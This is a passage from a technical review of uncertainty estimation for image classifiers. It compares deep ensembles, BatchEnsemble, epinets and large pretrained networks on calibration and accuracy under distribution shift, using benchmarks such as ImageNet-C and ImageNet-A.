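Averaging has no such guarantee for accuracy. With two possible labels, three networks might give the true label probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. On an image of a T. rex, averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If one puts 0.9 on "triceratops" and another puts 0.9 on "African crocodile", the ensemble's confidence is at most 0.5, low enough to suggest that the prediction may be wrong. If both put 0.9 on "triceratops", the ensemble's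 confidence stays at 0.9.

### The 2019 benchmark

The strongest evidence for ensembles under distribution shift came from Ovadia and colleagues, who compared seven approaches:

- an ordinary network
- the same network with temperature rescaling
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of one network switched off
- dropout in the last layer only
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight
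- variational inference in the last layer only
- an ensemble of ten networks

For images, they used handwritten digits (rotated or shifted sideways), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs as in ImageNet-C, but with 16 types of corruption instead of 15. The ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s. They couldn't get full variational inference to work well on ImageNet, which left six methods there.

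Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the damage increased. On lightly damaged photographs, the methods had similar calibration errors. On heavily damaged ones, the ensemble had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy. The table gives results over all the damaged versions of ImageNet. Its last column shows the calibration error that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

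| Method | Median log-loss | Median calibration error | Upper-quartile calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.91 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature rescaling | 2.84 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.05 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 2.86 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 3.50 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.45 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble cut the ordinary network's calibration error by about two thirds, so its confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy. Its lead in log-loss was smaller, and it still gave the true label little probability on a typical damaged image. Its log-loss of 2.45 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 8.7% for the true label, compared with 5.4% for the ordinary network.

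Most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five networks, although CIFAR-10 results kept improving slightly up to 50. Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles did well only because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement under medium or heavy damage. This test is limited because doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

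Results were more mixed on data other than photographs. Ensembles did best on newsgroup posts and on DNA sequences from bacteria, but variational inference did best on handwritten digits. On click records for online ads, dropout overtook ensembles on the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities) once more than 60% of the categorical entries had been replaced at random. The DNA test mixed known and unknown bacteria, and even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or more.

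The benchmark made deep ensembles the standard comparison for newer methods. Fort and colleagues note that Gustafsson and colleagues independently found in 2019 that ensembles tended to beat approximate Bayesian networks, particularly under distribution shift. Zamyatin and colleagues followed Ovadia and colleagues' protocol with an 18-layer ResNet and got a similar result. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble reduced log-loss from 2.55 to 1.68 and calibration error from 0.323 to 0.206, which is still large. Accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%.

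### When averaging makes confidence too low

An ensemble is often better calibrated than its members because averaging lowers confidence and most neural networks are overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* that lowering confidence is no longer an advantage when the members are already well calibrated.

Suppose two networks label 100 drawings as rabbits or ducks. One relies on the ears and the other on the outline, and their mistakes are independent. Each assigns a probability of 0.8 to its chosen label and is right 80 times, so both are calibrated. They are both right on 64 drawings, both wrong on 4, and disagree on 32. When they agree, their average confidence is 0.8, but they are right on 64 of 68 drawings, or 94%. The average is too low because it doesn't count agreement between networks that use different clues as extra evidence.

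| | Calibration error | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Either network alone | 0 | 0.500 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.429 |
| Average, rescaled at T = 0.5 | 0 | 0.374 |

Averaging necessarily improves the log-loss but makes the calibration worse. A temperature of 0.5 corrects the calibration by sharpening averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06. Where the networks disagree, the averaged probabilities stay at 0.5.

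Rahaman and Thiery prove that, with two labels, the average of calibrated networks is underconfident unless the networks are identical. The shortfall grows with the squared differences between their probabilities, so the variety that makes an ensemble useful also makes it underconfident. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-loss |
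|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the rescaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, then one temperature for the average | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the networks before averaging gave the worst calibration. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then choosing one temperature for the averaged prediction, which keeps the ensemble's gains in accuracy and log-loss.

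Their evidence on shifted images is more limited. They trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks less confident. On test images with Gaussian noise, the calibration error was 6.6% for single networks and 15.1% for the ensemble. Choosing a temperature after averaging reduced the ensemble's error to 1.7%.

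A temperature tuned on clean photographs may not suit severely corrupted ones, because the two can need opposite corrections. Rahaman and Thiery's best temperatures were always below 1, which raises confidence. On the most severely corrupted images in Zamyatin and colleagues' test, the ensemble was still overconfident by about 20 percentage points, so it needed a temperature above 1 to lower its confidence.

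Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested the advice to tune the ensemble as a whole, using ensembles of four or eight networks on images, graphs, tables and text. A single temperature tuned for the whole ensemble generally worked better than a separate one for each network, but the gains were often modest, and on graphs the shared temperature could make calibration worse. Stopping training based on the ensemble's log-loss helped more consistently. The networks then trained past the point that was best for each one alone, so their individual log-losses generally got worse while the ensemble's improved.

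### What the disagreement estimates

Members of a deep ensemble share the same training data, so their disagreement comes only from the randomness of training. Epistemic uncertainty should also include how much the predictions would change if the researchers had collected different photographs. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) asked how much uncertainty an ensemble misses by leaving this out. They take a frequentist approach, treating uncertainty as the variation across repeats of the whole procedure with new data and new random starts.

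They imitated new data by giving the training examples random weights, so that some counted more than others. For ImageNet, they made four reweighted versions of the training set and trained four ResNet-18s on each. Differences among networks trained on the same version reflect the randomness of training, while differences between the versions' averages reflect the data. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary ensemble of four networks on the original data.

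The data component was about half the size of the training component on ImageNet, about a fifth on CIFAR-10, and slightly over half on a small set of skin-lesion images. On ImageNet, the ordinary ensemble's disagreement was about 91% of the training component, and the two measures ranked the test images similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87). An ensemble therefore captures most of the uncertainty that Jain and Bates estimate, but only about 61% of it on ImageNet (0.91 out of 1.5, counting the training component as 1 and the data component as 0.5).

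Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. This does not fit easily with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove.

Their mathematical argument assumes that some setting of the network's weights would give the true probabilities, which they acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks. Their main experiments also used ordinary test images. Under distribution shift, networks with the same design and training data can all make the same mistake, and if they make it with equal confidence, it doesn't increase the disagreement between them.

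### The cost, and BatchEnsemble

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to classify each photograph, and about ten times as much memory. Temperature rescaling adds almost no computation or memory to a single network.

BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2020, reduces the memory by having all members share one set of weights. In each layer, a member has only two short lists of numbers of its own. It multiplies the layer's inputs by one list and the outputs by the other:

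member's weight from input b to output a = shared weight × (member's number for output a) × (member's number for input b)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so ten separate networks need ten million for that layer. BatchEnsemble needs one million shared weights plus 2,000 numbers per member, or 1.02 million in total. All ten members can run in one batch, which saves time on parallel hardware, although each image still passes through the shared weights once per member.

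The saving limits how much the members can differ. For example, a layer might have two inputs, two outputs and shared weights that are all 1. A member whose output numbers are 1 and 2 and whose input numbers are 1 and 3 then has weights of 1, 3, 2 and 6. Once the first three weights are set, the fourth has to be 6, whereas a separately trained network could use any value there.

Wen, Tran and Ba reported that BatchEnsemble was competitive with deep ensembles on shifted images. Zamyatin and colleagues found much less benefit. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble's log-loss was 2.36, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the single network and the deep ensemble. Its calibration error was close to the single network's (0.308 versus 0.323), and its accuracy was slightly lower. Disagreement among its members was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble.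 In a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, the members' weights and predictions were nearly identical.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained a smaller network for 75 passes through the data, whereas the original study trained wider and deeper networks for 250 to 375 passes. They think this largely explains the different results, so BatchEnsemble may still work better in large networks.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on tables and time series in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, and it generally matched deep ensembles. To create a shift in the tables, they moved examples with extreme values from the training data to the test set. For Californian house prices, the typical error of both methods rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 under the shift, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single network's rose to 0.54. For a table of census records,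 BatchEnsemble used 7,584 parameters and the deep ensemble used 46,100.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that image networks may be a harder case because they reuse the same weights across the whole image, which could make it hard for members to become different. They concede that this doesn't explain the result on handwritten digits, where the network didn't reuse weights this way. The evidence that BatchEnsemble keeps an ensemble's benefits under shift is therefore mixed for image classifiers, and the most direct recent test went against it.

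## The case for adding a small uncertainty network: the epinet

BatchEnsemble saves memory but still runs the whole network once per member. The epinet avoids these repeated runs as well, by keeping one trained network and adding a small one that supplies the variation in predictions. In an ensemble of ten, each network separately learns to recognise fur, wheels and feathers, so estimating how much the predictions might vary means repeating all that learning in every network. Osband and colleagues, who introduced the epinet, point out that joint predictions improve as an ensemble grows, but computational demands often limit ensembles to ten networks or fewer.

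### A classifier with a second input

An ordinary classifier is a function f(x) that turns an image x into raw scores, one per label. An epistemic neural network is a function f(x, z) together with a probability distribution for z. The extra input z, called the epistemic index, carries no information about the image. The user draws it at random, and each value of z gives one version of the classifier. The prediction for a single image is an average over these versions:

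probability of label k = average over z of (probability of label k computed from the scores f(x, z))

For several images, the user multiplies the probabilities within each version before averaging:

probability of labels k and m for images x and y = average over z of (probability of k from f(x, z) × probability of m from f(y, z))

The two factors share the same z, which links the predictions. In the rabbit-and-duck example, z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A network that is certain of "rabbit" when z is positive and of "duck" when z is negative produces the diagonal table. A network whose scores don't change with z produces the table of quarters.

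A deep ensemble also fits this definition. Its z is a whole number from 1 to M, with each value equally likely, and f(x, z) is the output of network number z. Osband and colleagues prove that epistemic neural networks can express every Bayesian neural network, meaning a network with a probability distribution over its weights. Bayesian neural networks cannot express every epistemic neural network. For example, suppose the base network can only produce straight lines through the origin. Adding a multiple of z to its output moves the line up or down, which no setting of the base network's weight can reproduce. The variation can therefore come from a much smaller component outside the base network.

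### The parts of an epinet

An epinet adds two terms to the base network's scores:

f(x, z) = base(x) + learnable(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z)

The base network is an ordinary classifier, and the features are numbers it computes before producing its scores. For ImageNet, the learnable part takes as input the last hidden layer of a ResNet, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50.

The learnable part is a small network that takes the features and z and produces a table with one row for each component of z and one column for each label. It multiplies each row by the matching component of z and adds up the rows to get one adjustment per label. These adjustments are close to zero before training.

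The prior part has fixed random weights. It provides the variation that exists before the epinet is trained, and it is also multiplied by z. When z = 0, both adjustments are zero and the epinet returns the base network's scores.

The last ingredient is a stop-gradient. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The stop-gradient holds the base network's features fixed in the epinet's part of this calculation, so training doesn't adjust the base network to make its features more useful to the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that models trained this way did well on new data more reliably. The stop-gradient matters when the two networks train together, as they did in tests on synthetic data. For ImageNet, the researchers froze an already trained ResNet, so its weights couldn't change anyway.

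### How training removes variation where there is data

The fixed random network comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added one to each member of an ensemble and trained the rest of the member so that the sum of the two parts fitted the data. With enough capacity and training, the members agree on the training data but can still differ elsewhere. This disagreement encouraged the program to try unfamiliar actions. In a task where a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright, and each movement slightly reduced the reward, only the ensemble with fixed random networks learned to earn a positive reward.

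An epinet does the same with one network. Suppose it predicts a number y from a number x, its index z has one component, and it has training examples at x = 1 and x = 2 only. After training, its parts might look like this:

| x | Training example? | Prior part | Learnable part | Variation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8z | −0.8z | 0 |
| 2 | yes | −0.5z | 0.5z | 0 |
| 6 | no | 1.2z | −0.1z | 1.1z |

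Training draws many values of z and penalises the error for each. The correct answer at x = 1 is the same for every z, so the learnable part must output −0.8z to fit it every time. There is no training example at x = 6, so the learnable part's output there depends on how it extends what it learned at 1 and 2. It is unlikely to cancel the random function there, because training never required it to. If z has a standard deviation of 1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.1 at x = 6 and zero at the training examples. In practice the cancellation is imperfect, partly because of the penalty on large weights.

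The loss in this procedure scores one example at a time and contains no term for uncertainty or joint predictions. The variation that remains comes entirely from the prior part and from how the learnable part generalises. The method can fail if the learnable part also cancels the prior away from the training data. For example, if both parts were straight lines, cancelling the prior at x = 1 and x = 2 would cancel it everywhere, and the model would be just as certain at x = 6 as at x = 1.

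Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found a failure of this kind on a synthetic curve-fitting task with clusters of training points. An ensemble of ten networks lost its uncertainty in the gaps between clusters. So did an epistemic neural network with the usual kind of random prior network, whose output was nearly a straight line over the range of the data. A prior built from random cosine waves kept uncertainty that grew with distance from the data. This remedy requires a measure of distance that reflects how similar two inputs are, which is much harder to define for photographs than for points on a line. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values, even though the photograph still shows the same dog.

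Plain ensembles have a worse version of the same problem. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, note that fitting a straight line by ordinary means has a single best solution. Every ensemble member reaches it from any starting point, so the members never disagree, even with very little data. Deep networks with random starting points do differ, but the researchers found that adding prior functions could still improve an ensemble's joint predictions considerably. Bootstrapping, which perturbs the training data differently for each member, also helped when some inputs had much noisier labels than others. ImageNet's labels are fairly consistent, and the ImageNet epinets don't use bootstrapping.

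### An exact result for linear models

Bayesian linear regression begins with a probability distribution over possible lines and narrows it by an exact rule as data arrive. Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet made only of linear parts gives the same answer in the limit as the number of components in z grows. The proof requires that training add to each label a small random error that varies with z.

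For example, suppose y = slope × x + noise, where the unknown slope has mean 0 and variance 1 before any data, and the noise has variance 1. After one observation of y = 2 at x = 1, the exact rule gives the slope a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5.

In the epinet, the prior part is a random vector P of length 1, and the error added to the label uses another random vector C of length 1. Minimising the loss gives:

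slope = 1 + z · (P + C) / 2

variance of the slope = 0.5 + (P · C) / 2

The mean is already right, but the variance is right only if P and C are perpendicular (P · C = 0). When z has one component, P and C can each only be 1 or −1, so the variance is either 1 or 0. When z has 30 components, P · C is typically about 0.18 in size, so the variance is roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. Random vectors become closer to perpendicular as the number of components grows, so the variance approaches 0.5.

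The ImageNet epinet meets hardly any of the theorem's conditions. It classifies images with nonlinear networks, adds no random errors to the labels and has an index of only 30 components. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a linear model. Exact Bayesian inference from a false assumption can produce confident but wrong predictions, and the proof does not show that a random prior network sensibly describes the uncertainty in a ResNet's predictions about photographs. Osband and colleagues call the result a "sanity check". In 2018, Osband and colleagues also did not regard the theory behind prior functions as "a certificate of correctness" for complex settings.

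### The ImageNet epinet and what it costs

Osband and colleagues trained one epinet for each of four ResNets, with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers. The design was the same each time:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Base network | ResNet trained for 90 passes through the data, then frozen |
| Index z | 30 components, each from a standard normal distribution |
| Learnable part | one hidden layer of 50 units |
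| Prior part | a random, fixed network of the same design, plus 30 small random convolutional networks |
| Training | 9 passes through the data, with 5 values of z at each step |
| Prediction | average over 1,000 values of z |

The 30 convolutional networks take the photograph as input instead of the ResNet's features, and each component of z multiplies the output of one network. The learnable part receives only the features, so it can cancel the networks' outputs only to the extent that the features predict them. Some variation may therefore remain even on training photographs.

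Running a thousand versions of the classifier is practical because the base network's scores and features don't depend on z, so the computer calculates them once per photograph and reuses them for every value of z. It also runs the 30 convolutional networks once per photograph, and only the multipliers on their outputs change with z. Only the two small networks that take z as an input have to run again. A deep ensemble can't share work this way because its members have different weights from the first layer onwards.

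Judging by its layer sizes, the epinet needs about 3.3 million multiplications for each value of z, or 3.3 billion for a thousand values. One pass through a ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion, so the whole prediction takes less computation than two passes, compared with 100 passes for an ensemble of 100 networks. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues, who put the epinet's share of the operations below 50%. The share is smaller for deeper ResNets. Modern chips can also run many of the extra operations in parallel, sometimes with no added delay.

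The epinet's memory requirement is even smaller. Its learnable part has about 1.6 million weights, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. The matching prior network has another 1.6 million, and the convolutional networks have between 2 and 6 million, depending on how they treat the edges of the image. The whole epinet is therefore between a fifth and two fifths of the size of a ResNet-50. Lu and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the ResNet, but these layer sizes don't support that. It is still far smaller than the 99 extra networks in an ensemble of 100.

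The epinet is small, but using it requires choices that the theory doesn't determine. When Osband and colleagues varied the settings for ResNet-50, performance fell quickly once the prior part's output became too large. Adding a second hidden layer to the learnable part also made log-loss worse, although they suspect that more tuning would have helped. Performance changed little with the amount of label smoothing (moving a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others) or the number of index values per training step.

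### Results on ordinary photographs

On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, adding an epinet hardly changed the ResNets' classification error or marginal log-loss. Osband and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaging over more values of z, from 10 up to 3,000, didn't help either, and they concluded that "there is really no benefit to using an epinet" for marginal predictions. The epinet had a large advantage in joint log-loss, where it beat an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s.

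This is roughly what one would expect from the design. The base network is frozen, and the epinet's adjustments push the scores up for some values of z and down for others. Averaging over z cancels much of that movement, particularly when the base network strongly favours one label. Training also removes variation on photographs like those in the training set. The members of a deep ensemble, by contrast, learn different features and can correct one another's mistakes.

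Ensembles improved marginal predictions on ImageNet, but Osband and colleagues found that a deeper ResNet used the same memory more efficiently. The epinet therefore has no advantage over the ResNet for someone who wants a single label for an ordinary photograph. The argument for it as a robustness method is that, on unfamiliar photographs, the variation from its prior part might remain after training and lower the model's confidence.

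### Later uses

Since then, researchers have mostly used epinets and related networks to decide what data to collect. In *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, Zhu and Van Roy (2023) used epistemic neural networks to choose sequences of recommendations when users' feedback is rare and delayed, and reported large gains in simulations. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) applies the epinet to GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) attaches an epinet to frozen, pretrained networks to help select batches of molecules for testing, and warns that the design of the prior network can be critical.

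Other work uses the epinet to choose which examples people should label. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) does this for text, with the language model BERT as the base network. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) does it for numerical predictions and pairs the epinet with a separate output for aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead works with a fixed dataset and uses the epinet's samples to define a set of plausible values for each action.

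The largest applications have been to language models that learn from people's preferences between two answers. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put an epistemic neural network on top of the frozen features of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Using this network to choose which pairs of answers to compare greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used several small networks on top of a shared Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method trained on 200,000, although part of the gain came from other changes to the training. In both studies, a larger language model judged the answers in place of people.

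## The case for larger models and more data

Ensembles and epinets estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty. The rival view is that a classifier fails on a swimming alligator because it is bad at recognising alligators, so researchers should build a network that recognises them better. The best evidence for this view is the size of the gains on ImageNet-A, where accuracy has risen from about 2% for the original ResNet-50 to more than 90% for single networks trained on billions of web images, without any added uncertainty method.

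### Early results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the two test sets, they compared networks of different sizes and designs. These all learned only from ImageNet's own training photographs:

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
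| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Tripling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Changing the design helped more. Res2Net replaces ResNet's building blocks with ones that process features at several scales, and its 50-layer version easily beat the 152-layer ResNet. DeiT-small is a vision transformer, which divides a photograph into patches and learns which ones to relate to one another. It has about as many weights as Res2Net-50.

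Some of Res2Net-50's gain over ResNet-50 may come from making different mistakes rather than fewer, because ResNet-50 was used to filter the test images. This can't explain the whole gain, since VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 also differ from ResNet-50 in design but gained almost nothing.

Progress on ImageNet-O was slower. ResNet-152 scored 1.3 points above chance, and DeiT-base closed about a tenth of the gap between chance and a perfect score. Ordinary training trains a network to name known objects and includes no objects without a correct label.

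Extra training data gave mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its scores fell to 1.6% on ImageNet-A and 14.9% on ImageNet-O. Starting with ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, raised the scores to 11.4% and 21.9%, although the ImageNet-O gain means less because the two datasets overlap. Ten times as much data improved ResNet-50's ImageNet-A score less than Res2Net's new blocks did, and the researchers concluded that better architecture was more promising.

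That conclusion came from a single network design. Tang and colleagues tried the same extra data on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Their ImageNet-C score is 100 minus the mCE, so higher is better:

| Network | ImageNet-A, ImageNet only | ImageNet-A, with ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-C, ImageNet only | ImageNet-C, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 8.1% | 41.4 | 42.7 |
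| ViT-B/16 | 3.9% | 23.1% | 29.9 | 50.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformer did much worse than the ResNet on corrupted photographs, but with the extra data it did clearly better. The benefit of more data therefore depends on the network, and early tests on ResNets underestimated this benefit.

Tang and colleagues also found that larger networks were more robust in most design families. The exceptions included compact networks such as MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, whose larger versions were not reliably better.

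### One size of network, many ways to train it

ViT-B/16 has roughly 90 million weights, fewer than four ResNet-50s combined. Researchers have trained many networks of about this size and design, which helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of size:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 3.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 23.1% |
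| DeiT-base | ImageNet, with heavy data augmentation | 28.2% |
| SigLIP-B | 10 billion from the web | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2-B | 10 billion from the web | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 5.4 billion from the web | 62.4% |

The last three scores come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of networks built at Meta. These three were trained on images paired with text. An image network and a text network each turn their input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption and dissimilar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, the user encodes every class name as text and picks the class whose list is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

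Accuracy rises from 3.9% to 62.4% down the table while the size of the network hardly changes. The comparison isn't controlled, since the scores come from three research teams. The smallest Perception Encoder was also trained, in a last stage, to reproduce the outputs of a version about 20 times larger. Still, the training method matters as well as the amount of data. DeiT-base, trained on ImageNet alone, did better than ViT-B/16, which was trained on ten times as many images. Perception Encoder B was trained on about half as many images as the SigLIP networks but also did better.

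### Scores of the largest networks

The largest Perception Encoder has 1.9 billion weights in its image network and takes photographs 448 pixels wide. It classifies 92.6% of ImageNet-A correctly, slightly above the estimated human accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is lower, at 85.4%, partly because they include near-identical breeds of terrier that ImageNet-A leaves out.

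*DINOv3* (2025) describes a network of the same name that has 6.7 billion weights and learns from images without captions or labels. It is trained to produce matching descriptions of different crops of one picture and to reconstruct the features of hidden patches. Its developers started with about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion that cover visual concepts evenly. They added images resembling those in chosen datasets, as well as some public datasets, including ImageNet.

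Such a network has no list of classes, so the developers froze it and trained a single layer on top with ImageNet's labelled photographs. This is a linear probe. They tested other groups' networks in the same way, at 448 or 512 pixels:

| Network | Weights | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 1.9 billion | 89.3% | 89.0% | 22.7 |
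| DINOv3 | 6.7 billion | 88.4% | 86.9% | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.1 billion | 89.1% | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 1.1 billion | 87.3% | 81.7% | 24.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 18 billion | 87.9% | 81.6% | 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 3 billion | 87.9% | 74.5% | 29.5 |
| Web-DINO | 7 billion | 85.9% | 71.6% | 31.2 |

DINOv3 has the lowest error on ImageNet-C, at 19.6%, while ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. A difference in scaling couldn't account for a gap this large. If 19.6% were a plain error rate, dividing it by AlexNet's error to get an mCE would give at most 45, because AlexNet's error is 43.5% even on clean photographs. However, like other networks trained on web images, DINOv3 was probably trained on some images with similar damage.

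The number of weights poorly predicts a model's rank in the table. EVA-CLIP has about 16 times as many weights as DINOv2 and learned from 2 billion images rather than 145 million, yet the two are level on ImageNet-A and DINOv2 is much better on ImageNet-C. Web-DINO is about the size of DINOv3 but learned from less carefully selected data, and it scores 15 points lower on ImageNet-A.

Larger input images explain part of the progress on ImageNet-A, as expected, since many of its objects are small. In results listed by Bolya and colleagues, EVA-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet when the input resolution increased from 224 to 336 pixels.

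Bolya and colleagues also changed their training method one step at a time, keeping the data and the amount of computation fixed. They tracked accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and average accuracy over six test sets, which include ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-A and collections of drawings and unusual views:

| Change to training | Gain on ordinary ImageNet | Gain on the six-set average |
|---|---|---|
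| Twice as many images per training step | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Larger images at the end of training | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A different way of encoding the position of patches | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each change helped more on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. Extra training on 22 million captioned videos had a similar effect, raising the largest model's accuracy from 91.2% to 92.6% on ImageNet-A and from 85.2% to 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet.

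Neither the table of robustness results in *DINOv3* nor Bolya and colleagues' six test sets include ImageNet-O. A score for DINOv3 would be hard to interpret anyway, because its training images include ImageNet-22K, the source of ImageNet-O's "unknown" classes. Training sets with billions of web pictures presumably also contain many images of T. rex. With a vision-language model, a user can add "T. rex" to the list of class names, but this only helps with unknown classes that someone has thought of in advance.

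### How well the newer networks are calibrated

A network that gets 90% of ImageNet-A right could still be badly overconfident about the other 10%. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares the calibration of current and older networks on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that imitates the original. The older networks became more overconfident under shift, as in the 2019 benchmark. The current ones tended to be underconfident on ordinary photographs, and under shift they became better calibrated or slightly overconfident.

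Lower calibration error on harder images sounds like a triumph, but it can happen even when confidence responds too weakly to the shift. Suppose a network behaves like this:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 too low |
| Foggy photographs | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 too low |

Fog lowers this network's accuracy by 18 points but its confidence by only 7. The gap between the two shrinks because the network was underconfident on ordinary photographs. Correcting that underconfidence with a temperature below 1 would also raise its confidence on foggy photographs and leave it overconfident there.

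A user who doesn't modify such a network still benefits, because confident mistakes are usually the harmful ones. The result is weaker evidence that the network can detect unfamiliar images.

### Effective robustness

If a new network is better on ordinary photographs and also better on shifted ones, the second improvement may simply follow from the first. Taori and colleagues introduced a measure in 2020 to separate the two. They plotted many networks' accuracy on ordinary test images against their accuracy on shifted ones and found that the points often lay close to a line. Miller and colleagues reported the same strong relationship across more datasets in 2021. The line gives an expected score for any new network:

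effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy on shifted images that the line predicts

For example, the line might be shifted accuracy = 1.1 × ordinary accuracy − 0.2. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 0.80 should then get 0.68 on the shifted images. If it does, its effective robustness is zero, even if 0.68 beats every earlier network. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 0.76 should get 0.636. If it gets 0.70, its effective robustness is 0.064, which means it is more accurate on the shifted images than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

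Few networks or training methods in these studies had any effective robustness, but some large pretrained networks seem to have it. In the linear-probe table, EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 have the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, 87.9%, but differ by 7 points on ImageNet-A, so no single line relating the two accuracies can fit both networks. The network that does better on ImageNet-A does worse on ImageNet-C, so an advantage on one kind of shift need not carry over to another.

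The way a user turns a pretrained network into a classifier can also move it off the line:

| Network | Method | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Perception Encoder | linear probe | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | linear probe | 89.1% | 84.6% |

For both networks, the layer trained on ImageNet scores about 4 points higher than zero-shot classification on ordinary photographs but 4 to 6 points lower on ImageNet-A. This may be because the layer learns patterns in ImageNet's photographs, such as typical backgrounds, that don't hold in other images. The exact differences are uncertain because the zero-shot and linear-probe scores come from different teams and SigLIP 2 received larger images in the linear-probe test.

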